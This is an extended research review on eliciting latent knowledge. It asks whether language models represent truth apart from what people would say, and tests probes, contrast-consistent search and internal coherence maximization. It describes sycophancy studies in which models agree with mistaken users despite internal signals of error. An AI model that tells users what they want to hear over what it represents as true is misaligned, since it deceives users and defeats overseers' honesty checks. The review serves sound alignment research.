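Most of the counterexamples assume that simulating a human is simpler or faster than translating what the predictor knows. Christiano discussed when this assumption would be false in a 2022 exchange with Collin Burns. The exchange was about a method by Burns and colleagues that searches a model's activations for logically consistent answers. Christiano wrote that if a model represents truth as a single direction in its activations, answering honestly is much simpler than almost any of the cheating strategies from 2021. A linear probe on 4,000 activations would need 4,000 weights and one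 constant, far fewer parameters than any model of human reasoning. On this view, how simply the model represents truth matters more than whether a method uses labels, because both kinds of method depend on that simplicity.

Burns expected future models to represent truth much as existing ones represent sentiment. A model that reads a series of correct answers to hard questions should predict that the next answer will be correct too, so keeping track of what is true helps it. Burns put the probability at 75–80% that models would represent truth in the necessary way, even on questions beyond human knowledge. Most of that probability came from cases where developers could bring this about with suitable prompts or small changes to training. Christiano thought the odds were better than even, at least for models somewhat beyond human level, but found it less clear why a model would have a simple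 representation of facts that no human understands. Neither had direct evidence about such models.

The closest experiment uses a reporter that is simple by design, a linear probe. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) describes and repeats work from 2023 by Mallen and Belrose, who trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained linear probes on the models' activations using only prompts without "Bob." On prompts with "Bob," where the models answered incorrectly, the probes could still recover the correct answers, so the models represented those answers in a simple form. But people knew the answers to these questions, so the probes could have been detecting what most people would say.

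In the 2021 counterexamples, the reporter builds its own model of human reasoning, which makes a human simulator much larger than a linear probe. But a predictor may already contain a model of people that the reporter can reuse. Christiano and colleagues recognized this possibility and set it aside because they thought a reporter that models people by itself would be harder to rule out. For language models, which learn by predicting what people write, reuse may be the more important case. If a model has one direction for what is true and another for what people would say, a linear probe can read either with the same number of weights and in the same time, so a penalty on complexity or computation would not favor the direct translator over the human simulator.

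## Do language models represent what people would say apart from what is true?

Language models have an obvious reason to represent what people would say. Developers train them to predict human writing, which depends heavily on what the writer believes. A pediatrician and a parent who thinks vaccines cause autism will finish the same sentence about a child's checkup differently, and a model will predict better if it works out which of them is writing. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), OpenAI researchers expected future models to be very good at predicting what people will think and say, and warned that such a model might simply reproduce human judgments if trained on them.

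It is less obvious why a model would also represent the truth separately. Much of what people write about simple matters is correct, so a model could predict it well without doing so. Burns guessed in 2022 that the models of the time had a feature for roughly what a person would call true, but no separate feature for truth. A much more capable model would have a use for one. Burns argued that tracking the truth helps a model continue a series of correct answers, and this argument is strongest for questions that no person can answer, because the model can't rely on what a person would say. To encourage a model to track the truth, Burns had in mind prompts suggesting that a truthful, superhuman author might have written the text. Burns also thought it much easier to get a model to represent whether a statement is true than to get it to say so, and a probe needs only the representation.

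Burns raised a doubt about this argument that the 2022 essay calls "Worry 2," which is that a model may know something without connecting it to a sentence. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go and chess better than any person, has concepts that are not tied to language. Similarly, a language model might predict the course of a chemical reaction very accurately and never compute whether the English sentence "this reaction gives off heat" is true. A probe applied to that sentence might then find only what a person would think of it. Christiano was most concerned about this worry, especially for systems that don't learn from human writing, which ties a model's beliefs to things people say.

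A language model may also have no view of its own. It learns to continue text by physicists, astrologers and fictional villains, and some researchers describe it as choosing whichever character best suits the context. If so, "what the model takes to be true" might mean only what its current character takes to be true. Burns expected a model to routinely track only a few truth-like properties, and to work out whether, say, Bill Gates would agree with a statement only when the text called for it. That was a guess, but experiments can test whether a truth feature changes with the character.

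### Measuring salience

If a model represents both what people would say and what is true, which one a method finds depends on how salient each is. Researchers have measured salience in several ways, which may not agree.

One measure is a feature's share of variance, the fraction of the spread in a model's activations that it accounts for. Suppose that statements people would accept lie 4 units from statements they would reject along one direction, and that true statements lie 1 unit from false ones along a perpendicular direction. If the two properties are unrelated and each divides the statements in half, their variances are 4 and 0.25, because two equal groups a distance d apart have variance d²/4. Whether people would accept a statement then accounts for 94% of the combined variance. *Principal component analysis*, which finds the direction of greatest variance without using labels, would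 find the direction for human acceptance rather than the one for truth.

The imbalance also matters when there are labels. A simple probe trained only on truths that people accept and falsehoods that they reject uses the direction from the average falsehood to the average truth, which runs 4 units along opinion for each unit along truth. Measured from the midpoint, a falsehood that people accept lies at +2 on opinion and −0.5 on truth. Its score is 4 × 2 − 1 × 0.5 = 7.5, so the probe classifies it as true.

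Another measure is how many labeled examples a probe needs. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes to tell correct statements from incorrect ones. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 25 labeled examples gave 90% of the AUC that the full data gave. AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

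OpenAI researchers suggested measuring the salience of the right answer by how accurately a linear probe can predict it. On a set of language tasks, probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole model on the same labels reached 82%. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on a weaker model's labels, which contained errors, a new probe trained on correct labels reached 78%. By this measure, fine-tuning can make the right answer more salient even when some of the labels are wrong.

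Researchers can also examine what a search without labels finds. Canavan and colleagues took math problems with one correct and one incorrect solution and marked one of the two at random. When the mark was a note that a character agreed with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when the mark was extra punctuation, and less than 2 when it was a change of tense. The researchers inferred that agreement is the most salient of the three to the model. The inference is reasonable, but the only evidence for it is the loss of accuracy, so salience can't independently explain that loss.

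No measure of salience has become standard, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lists finding a good definition among its open problems. In the example above, truth accounts for 6% of the variance, but a probe trained on enough varied labels could still read it perfectly if the activations contained little noise. Truth would then be salient if measured by probe accuracy but not if measured by share of variance.

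### Playing Darwin

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (June 2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black ran the most direct test of whether a model's representation of truth changes with the character it plays. They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five period types, such as a Renaissance advisor. For each character, they generated 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They trained a truth probe on 800 true and 800 false statements unrelated to the characters, and compared its scores before and after the model took on each role.

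When instructed to play a character, the model gave the character's identity every time it was asked. Copies fine-tuned on 300 answers written in character did so 98.4% of the time. But the fine-tuning raised the truth scores of the characters' false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The researchers also presented claims as the model's own and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned copies stood by the character's false beliefs 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for statements that were accepted in the character's time and are still true.

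Playing a character did affect the model's truth scores. When the researchers only instructed the model to play a role, its scores fell for every kind of statement. On the probe's raw scale, they fell by 0.91 for falsehoods the character believed and by 1.88 for falsehoods the character would have rejected. Heavier training had larger effects. A more thorough method of instilling a character raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by 0.12 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the model defended them 62% of the time. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which can make a model endorse harmful views on unrelated subjects, raised the scores of falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities by 0.28. So a model can play a character with little change in its truth feature, but training can change the feature.

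Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether the model represents "endorsed by the era" and "true" as the same property. They trained a second probe to tell the falsehoods a character would have believed from those the character would have rejected, and it was right 95.2% of the time. The *cosine similarity* between its direction and the truth probe's was −0.003. This measure is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles, and two random directions would typically give about 0.02. The truth probe's average score was −1.10 for endorsed falsehoods, −0.97 for rejected ones, and +0.41 for statements true both then and now, so endorsement by the era did not raise a falsehood's truth score.

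The right angle between the two probes is weaker evidence than it seems. A language model wrote the two sets of falsehoods from different instructions. One asked for genuine misconceptions and superseded theories, while the other allowed invented historical events. The second probe may have learned to tell famous old errors from made-up claims, which is not quite the same as learning what people of the era believed. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one kind of truth worked on another, while a version that gives little weight to directions in which the activations barely vary explained 98%. Two probes can therefore look unrelated by ordinary cosine similarity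 and still have much in common.

A larger limitation is that the study uses modern consensus as its standard of truth. The truth probe may be detecting what an educated person would say today. If so, the experiment only separated what Victorians would say from what educated people would say today.

### Whose belief is it?

Psychologists test whether children understand other minds using stories in which a character has a false belief. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two studies from 2024 that used such stories to study language models. Zhu and colleagues gave the stories to two models with 7 billion parameters and trained linear probes on their activations. The probes could separately decode what the character believed and what was happening in the story. Bortoletto and colleagues extended this to several model families. When the wording of the prompt changed, the representations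 of what was happening stayed fairly stable, but those of the character's belief shifted, even with changes that should not matter. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions represented beliefs better.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models*, studied how models separate what a person believes from what is true. Their models read sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red" and then completed a sentence about what Anna thinks or about the facts. Models with 7 billion parameters could reliably keep track of who had seen what, while those with 3 billion could not. To find where a model stores the color, the researchers copied a small part of its activations from one run into another and checked whether the answer changed.

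One slice holds the color without marking whether it is Anna's belief or the fact. Changing it altered answers about reality almost as much as answers about belief, with 89–95% of the effect carrying over. A different slice, called a router, selects which color to report at the point where the model reads the question. The routers for belief and reality are nearly at right angles, and the pattern held in three model families.

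If this mechanism is general, a model may not permanently label each statement with both whether people believe it and whether it is true. It may distinguish the two only when the text requires one or the other. A probe's results would then depend heavily on how the researcher worded the question. But these stories supply both the belief and the fact, so the model doesn't need to know anything about the world. The experiments show that a model can represent two people's views of a situation separately, as a simulator must. They don't test whether one of those views is the model's own.

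### Popular errors and agreeable users

Common misconceptions are a better test, because the most frequent answer in human writing can be the wrong one. Cho and colleagues tested eleven models of up to 14 billion parameters. Probes did far better than measures based on the models' output, such as the probability a model gives when asked whether its answer is true, on questions designed to draw out popular errors, but the two did equally well on standard questions. So the models' activations held information about correctness that popular errors had kept out of their answers. This counts against the idea that these models represent only the most common opinion. But people also write articles debunking popular errors, so the information could still be a record of what better-informed people say. The probes also did little better than guessing on new data sets until the researchers trained them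 on several data sets together.

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) studied *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its user. They gave models questions along with a user's proposed answer, such as 18 − 12 = 5, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly without a suggested answer. They then compared the model's activations when it agreed with a correct user and with a mistaken one. In the early layers of the main model, Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the two kinds of agreement had almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, though it partly recovered in the last layers. The pattern recurred in four other models. Adding the direction for mistaken agreement to the activations as the model ran, a technique called *steering*, made it accept more wrong answers and hardly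 affected its agreement with correct ones.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, in twelve open models from five companies. Largely the same heads were active when a model judged a false statement by itself and when a user pressed it to accept one. Switching off those heads in a small model, Gemma-2-2B, raised its rate of agreeing with mistaken users from 28% to 81%. Its accuracy in judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%, so other parts of the model must also carry enough information to judge facts. Many of the same heads were involved on matters of opinion, where there is no right answer, but the direction for agreeing with the user was nearly at right angles to the one for factual error, with a cosine similarity between −0.14 and 0.14.

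Pandey's findings also suggest that training can make a model much less sycophantic without removing its internal signal of error. When Meta updated Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3 by retraining the same base model, sycophancy fell about tenfold, but the shared heads remained.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about inferring distinct mechanisms from distinct directions. It again found that agreeing with a mistaken user and agreeing with a fact occupy different regions of the activations. On a scale from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identity, the overlap between the two regions was 0.15 to 0.20, compared with about 0.32 between random halves of the same data. Steering sharply reduced sycophantic agreement, while agreement with correct statements of hard fact stayed above 70%. Yet the steering direction overlapped almost equally with both regions, so the geometry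 did not explain why steering affected one kind of agreement so much more.

Ying and colleagues designed a test to separate what is true from what a user expects to hear. They told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that false statements met the user's expectation and true ones violated it. They labeled statements that met the expectation as honest, so a probe that tracked only the facts should have an AUC near 0, and one that tracked only the user's expectation should have one near 1. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55, which fits neither. The instruction to be dishonest may have completely changed how the model represented the statements.

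The same probes also did poorly at detecting when a model gave up its own answer to please a user, and the training that turns a model into a chat assistant seems to be part of the reason. Before that training, probes trained on ordinary truths had an AUC of 0.74 on this task in two Llama models. Afterward, the AUC was 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter one. How separately a model represents truth and agreeableness therefore depends partly on its chat training.

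### Questions that people cannot answer

These studies make it likely that language models of moderate size distinguish the facts from what a particular user, character or era would say. Burns's guess about the models of 2022 looks too pessimistic if it means that they represent only popular opinion, but it could still be right if "what a human would say" means what a well-informed human would say. Every statement in these experiments has an answer that people know, because the researchers needed labels. A model with one feature for informed opinion and another for the opinion of the particular user, character or era could produce all the results above. In the 2021 counterexamples, the simulated human may be the best-informed person available, and none of these experiments separates that person's judgment from the model's own.

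There is even less evidence about how prominent these features are. Canavan and colleagues' agreement test compares the two kinds of feature most directly, and a character's stated approval was prominent enough to draw most methods away from the correct answer. But the test used school mathematics, a model with 8 billion parameters and an opinion written into the prompt, so it doesn't show how prominent a model's general sense of human opinion is when the prompt doesn't mention one. The other studies mostly trained their probes with labels for the property they were looking for, which shows that a feature is readable but not that a method without such labels would find it first. The open models they examined have at most 72 billion parameters and are well behind the strongest systems of 2026, to which Burns's argument applies more strongly.

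A better test would need questions that a model answers much better than people do and whose answers are on record. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* used one such task, in which a model reads two blog posts and judges which is more likely to be by a man. Researchers could collect people's guesses on pairs like these, then train one probe on the guesses and another on the recorded answers. If the direction for people's guesses explained more of the variance, needed fewer labels to find, and was the one that a search without labels returned, that would be direct evidence that methods with few or no labels will tend to find the human simulator.

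## Does a search for logical consistency find the truth?

Unreliable labels would matter less if a method could find a model's truth feature without using labels. The best-known attempt is *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. It searches a model's activations for a direction that obeys the rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. The "look consistent game" allowed every check that people can run. CCS uses only this one, but Burns and colleagues tried it on real language models.

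### From questions to a probe

The method starts with a list of yes-or-no questions without answers. The researchers turn each question into a *contrast pair*, two texts that differ only in whether they end in "Yes" (x⁺) or "No" (x⁻), such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No." The model reads both, and the researchers record its activations at the end of each.

The two sets of activations differ because one text is true and the other false, but also because the texts end in different words, which usually makes the bigger difference. A probe that detected only the last word would look perfectly consistent, with a probability of 1 for every "Yes" text and 0 for every "No" text. *Normalization* is meant to remove the difference caused by the words. The researchers average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each of them, then do the same for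 the "No" texts. Suppose that, along some direction, true "Yes" texts sit at 11 and false ones at 9. If half of them are true, the average is 10, and after the subtraction the true texts sit at +1 and the false ones at −1, so only the difference between true and false remains.

The last step trains a linear probe on the normalized activations. For each pair, the loss is the sum of two terms:

consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

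confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that gives every text 0.5 meets this condition but is useless. The confidence term penalizes this probe because the term is zero only if one of the two probabilities is zero. The probe's total loss is therefore 0 + 0.5² = 0.25, while a probe that gives 0.9 to the "Yes" text and 0.2 to the "No" text has a loss of (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05.

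The probe's answer to a question is "yes" if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5. The loss is the same if the two probabilities are swapped, so it doesn't determine whether a high probability means "true" or "false." Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and reported the better accuracy. They also outlined a way to determine which one it means without labels, using statements joined by "and."

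### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues compared CCS with *zero-shot* answers, which a model gives without being shown any examples. They adjusted these answers so that half came out each way, because models often lean toward one answer whatever the question. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten data sets, compared with 67.2% for the adjusted zero-shot answers. Its accuracy also varied less with the wording of the questions, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points compared with 6.1. CCS did worse than zero-shot answers on one of the five models, and it was well below probes trained with labels.

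Another test, closer to the method's purpose, tried to make models give answers they knew to be wrong. The researchers began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A direct translator would hold up in the same way. But models behaved much the same when the opening questions had correct answers, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

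CCS probes also worked on tasks they had not trained on. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other data sets, so it wasn't relying on some quirk of the reviews. These results are evidence that CCS finds something closely related to truth on questions people can answer, but a feature that simulates human answers would also be closely related to truth on those questions.

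### One misconception, two features

Suppose one of the questions is whether an astronaut on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. The answer is no, but many people believe it is yes. Assume the model has a truth feature, which gives 0.95 to the text with the answer "no" and 0.05 to the text with the answer "yes", and a simulator feature, which does the reverse.

| | p(x⁺), "Yes" | p(x⁻), "No" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
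|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth feature | 0.05 | 0.95 | (0.05 − 0.05)² = 0 | 0.05² = 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Simulator feature | 0.95 | 0.05 | (0.95 − 0.95)² = 0 | 0.05² = 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The losses are identical because the two features give the same pair of numbers in opposite order. On a question that people get right, they give the same numbers in the same order. Adding more questions therefore can't separate the two features, even if every added question is about a popular myth.

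The tie breaks only if one feature gives more extreme probabilities. If the truth feature gave 0.80 and 0.20, its loss would be 0.04, or 16 times the simulator's. Training can push a probe's probabilities toward 0 and 1 by scaling up its weights, but the weights need less scaling along a direction where the activations are already far apart. So the method favors prominent features, whether or not they have anything to do with truth.

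### Any yes-or-no property will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved a more general result. Take any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It could be whether the question begins with the letter W. Now define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

where q is the question. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to each question is h(q): "yes" if the question begins with W and "no" otherwise.

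A companion theorem starts from a probe that has already been through training. Pick any set of answers you like. Wherever the probe's answer differs from yours, replace both of its probabilities p with 1 − p. The new probe gives exactly your answers. Its loss is the same as before, provided that the confidence term treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. (The original term favors those near 0, and Farquhar and colleagues corrected this.)

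These theorems are about the loss, and they don't determine which probe training will find. A linear probe can apply a rule to new questions only if the model's activations already encode that rule along some direction, which isn't the case for most rules. In practice, the result therefore depends on which properties the model encodes this way and how prominently. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but argue that the success of CCS has to come from such facts about the model and the training, because the loss doesn't single out truth.

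### Banana and shed

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind then planted other features to see whether CCS would find them. They used three language models, the largest of them Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, and trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points. They also ran two standard methods that search for structure without labels: principal component analysis on the difference between the two texts' activations, and *k-means*, which sorts those differences into two clusters.

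In the first experiment, each contrast pair consisted of a film review labelled positive and the same review labelled negative. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. A probe that separated the two words would be right about the reviews only half the time. Without the added words, all the methods did well on Chinchilla. With them, the accuracy of the unsupervised methods on the reviews fell to about 50%. Principal component analysis and k-means mostly separated "Banana" from "Shed", and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. The feature a CCS probe found depended on its random starting point. Probes trained on labels continued to work, so the model still represented whether a review was positive.

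This result puzzled some readers. Both texts in a pair end in the same added word, so a probe that detects "Banana" gives them the same probability. The consistency term is then 1, the worst possible value, and such a probe should never win. The DeepMind team replied that the probe had learned something else, namely whether the added word and the label go together in a particular way:

| Probe | "Positive. Banana" | "Negative. Banana" | "Positive. Shed" | "Negative. Shed" | Loss per pair |
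|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects "Banana" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | At least 1 |
| Detects "Positive" with "Banana," or "Negative" with "Shed" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The probe in the bottom row is perfectly consistent. Averaging p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) gives 1 for every banana review and 0 for every shed review. The probe computes an *exclusive or* (XOR), which depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds. Normalization removes the direction that separates "Positive" from "Negative" but not the XOR direction.

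The reply assumes that a language model gives this odd combination its own direction, although the model seems to have no use for it. Marks (2024) doubted this and ran experiments to refute it, but reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* that linear probes could read such combinations. Stronger normalization would not be an easy fix, because truth is also a combination of this kind here. A text that labels a review is true if the review and the label are both positive or both negative, so removing every combination that involves the label would also remove the truth feature.

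### Alice's opinion

The next experiment replaced "Banana" and "Shed" with a distraction that might occur in practice. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and said whether she thought the review was positive or negative, which the researchers chose at random. It then asked the model what it thought. On Chinchilla, CCS and the other unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did poorly on the reviews themselves. A smaller model tuned to follow instructions was more resistant, and showed the effect as clearly only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

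The two statements in each contrast pair end with "I think it is positive" and "I think it is negative." The probe may have found a simulator feature, or, more simply, it may only check whether the last word matches the one attributed to Alice. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their data fit both explanations.

The last of these experiments removed the stated opinion. The task was to say which of two topics a passage was about, and half the passages were about companies. The prompt opened with three worked examples. In the altered version, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, and the prompt explained that she opposed capitalism and avoided the word "company". On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but did well on other topics. The other two methods mostly gave the correct answer.

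This experiment is the closest of the three to the SmartVault problem, because the probes were accurate in general and wrong exactly where the character was wrong. But the contrast pairs end with "Alice says" and a choice. A probe that tracked whether the whole sentence was accurate would also give Alice's answer, because Alice would say it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the probe tracked Alice's belief rather than the model's own view of the topic. The effect also did not appear on the two smaller models.

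### Replications and a partial fix

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, repeated these experiments on newer models and tried to remove the distractions. They averaged the activations of the two texts in each pair, which cancels anything on which the texts take opposite values, including truth. What is left is whatever the texts share, such as an added word. They sorted the pairs into clusters by these averages and normalized each cluster separately. Banana reviews then lose what they have in common, and so do shed reviews. These are the accuracies on film reviews for Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters:

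| Added to the prompt | Probe with labels | CCS | CCS with clusters | Top principal component | Top component with clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two random words | 94% | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% |
| Alice's opinion | 85% | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% |

The random words again misled the probes. Alice's opinion had a weaker effect than in 2023. It brought most CCS probes down to about chance on the reviews, but only a few had learned to predict Alice. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the experiment about companies on any of the three models they tried.

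Clustering helps remove distractions that both texts in a pair share. A simulator feature would take opposite values on the two texts, so it would cancel in the average, as truth does, and clustering would not remove it. Laurito and colleagues say that their method does not separate a model's knowledge from knowledge the model attributes to someone else.

### Do the contrast pairs do the work?

In the original tests, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy. Two methods with no consistency term did almost as well. The top principal component of the differences between the texts in each contrast pair reached 70.1%, and a search for a direction along which the differences form two groups reached 70.2%. This suggested that most of the performance came from the contrast pairs. Farquhar and colleagues reached a similar view after finding that CCS and principal component analysis agreed on more questions than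 their accuracies alone would predict.

Laurito and colleagues explain part of the agreement with some algebra. Let X and Y be the positions of the two normalized texts along a direction. Both average zero, so the variance of the difference is

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

where E stands for the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the texts lie far from the center, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when the two texts of a pair lie on opposite sides, which corresponds to consistency. Principal component analysis maximizes this sum, so it is looking for something much like what CCS looks for.

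*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) tested the two parts of the CCS loss separately, training 30 probes on each data set with Llama-2-7B. On five data sets where CCS did well, probes trained with only the confidence term averaged between 81% and 100% accuracy, while those trained with only the consistency term averaged between 60% and 70%. Consistency alone is easy to satisfy along a direction where the activations barely vary, because every text then gets a probability near 0.5. The confidence term, which was meant to rule out this useless solution, also pushes the probe toward directions where the activations vary widely, and most of its value seems to come from this push toward prominent features.

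The consistency requirement still helps. When the researchers recorded activations at the final period instead of the answer word, the top principal component was only 51% to 56% accurate on three of the data sets, while CCS typically reached 92% to 98%. On those data sets, the second or fourth component separated true from false with at least 92% accuracy. So truth was a prominent feature but not the most prominent one, and a search that also required opposite values within each pair could find it.

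Using contrast pairs also assumes that each answer is correct about equally often, as was the case in all of the data sets in the 2022 tests. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that an uneven split can make the method fail. Normalization is a likely reason. In the earlier example, true "Yes" texts were at 11 and false ones at 9. If 90% of them are true, the average is 10.8, and subtracting it leaves the true texts at only +0.2 and the false ones at −1.8. The truth feature is then faint for nine-tenths of the questions. Researchers can balance a data set if they know the answers, but they would want to use CCS on questions where they don't.

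### Critics and defenders

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that unsupervised methods find whatever feature is most prominent. They expect later methods to have the same problem as CCS, because it is useful for a language model to represent the beliefs of many different people, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Researchers could add rules about "and," "or" and "if," but these would exclude only sets of beliefs that break them, so a method could still find the beliefs of a careful, well-informed human.

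Burns and colleagues argued that few features in a language model are likely to be consistent across negations, and that truth tends to be one of the prominent ones. In some of their tests, the method worked reasonably well with a single contrast pair. On this reading, a search for consistency rules out features such as a question's length or topic, unless the model has combined them with the answer word. Someone still has to choose among the remaining features, which Burns hoped would be few enough to list and examine.

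Schouten and Bloem's work supports part of each view. They replaced CCS's training with an equation that gives a list of directions, ranked by how strongly the paired texts are opposed along each one compared with ordinary variation. The results don't depend on a random starting point. The questions in the COPA data set ask which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. CCS averaged 59% accuracy on them, and its best result was 68%. The top direction on the list was sentiment, because the two answers often differ in whether they describe something pleasant. In a question about a host who served dinner, for example, it separated the answer that the guests went hungry from the answer that they were gracious. The next direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time.

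The objection to CCS doesn't rest on artificial distractions, because nobody had planted sentiment in COPA. But truth was probably near the top of a short list of directions, as defenders of CCS would expect. The scores could also serve as a warning, since one direction scored far above the rest where CCS worked reliably, and several had similar scores where it didn't. However, Schouten and Bloem needed to know the answers to identify the second direction as truth.

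These experiments do not test the most important alternative to the truth that the methods might find, which is what people in general believe. The closest evidence comes from questions that play on popular misconceptions. Farquhar and colleagues found that the unsupervised methods did poorly on such questions with an ordinary prompt to Chinchilla, and better when the prompt warned against common myths. Laurito and colleagues got a similar result on Mistral-7B with different questions. A probe trained with labels reached 81% accuracy with or without the warning, so the information was equally available in both cases. With the warning, the top principal component rose from 66% to 79%, and CCS from 66% to 73%.

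The warning seems to have made truth more prominent. If so, something else was competing with truth when the warning was absent, and popular belief is an obvious candidate. Laurito and colleagues scored the probes only against the correct answers, so their figures don't show whether the probes that went wrong gave the answers most people would give.

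## Do newer coherence methods still follow the most prominent concept?

Contrast-consistent search compares each statement only with its negation, and many properties besides truth pass that check. *Internal coherence maximization* (ICM) sets a stronger requirement by searching for labels across a whole data set that predict one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a 2025 paper by a team mostly from Anthropic, introduced ICM and applied it to *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further as assistants.

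### Labels that predict each other

Suppose the data set is a list of claims, each of which needs the label True or False. To test one label, ICM puts all the other claims and their labels into a prompt, adds the claim in question, and reads off the probability that the model gives to its current label. The *mutual predictability* of the whole set is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

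P(D) = Σ log Pr(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled claims)

Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ its label and D the labeled data set. The sum is high when the labels follow a rule that the model can infer from the examples.

"Label everything True" is such a rule, so the method also needs logical constraints. Two different answers to a math problem can't both be right, and reply A can't be both better and worse than reply B. The full score is

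U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

where I(D) counts contradictions and α is a weight, usually 50. With that weight the count matters little. A contradictory pair adds 2 to I(D), and a rise of 0.04 in P(D) is enough to make up for it. The search therefore repairs contradictions directly.

Nobody can try every set of labels for 2,000 claims, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to eight claims.
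2. Pick a claim and give it the label that the model finds most probable, given the labels so far.
3. If the new label contradicts another one, try the consistent combinations and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U(D) rises. If U(D) falls by an amount Δ, keep the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that drops as the search goes on.

A change that lowers the score by 5 is accepted 61% of the time at the starting temperature of 10, and less than 1% of the time at a temperature of 1. The search can also return to claims it has already labeled. When the researchers deliberately made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy on one data set fell only moderately.

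These are the accuracies for Llama 3 base models with 8 billion parameters (the math task) or 70 billion (the rest):

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | ICM | Same model given labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school math problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer to a question that invites a misconception correct? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which of two assistant replies is better? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowdworkers' labels) |
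| Which of two blog posts is by a man? | Not tested | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The second row is weaker evidence against a simulator of popular opinion than it looks. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, that part of the answer key had leaked into that test. The consistency rule forced two answers to the same question to share a label whenever the key gave them the same one. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers to a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government. The rule gives all four the same label, so a model that firmly rejects one of them also gets the other three right. ICM did only moderately worse on this data set without the rule, so the leak probably explains only part of the result.

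### Eighty percent against sixty

The blog task is more informative because people are bad at it. Given two posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the task is to tell which is which. Five native speakers labeled 100 of the test pairs and got 60% right. ICM got 80%, about the same as prompting with many correct labels.

A human simulator should have scored near the annotators' 60%. If ICM gets 80 of every 100 pairs right and the annotators get 60, the two must disagree on at least 20. The human figure comes from only 100 pairs, so it could be off by 10 points, but an error of 20 is very unlikely. ICM therefore wasn't reproducing the annotators' judgment on this task.

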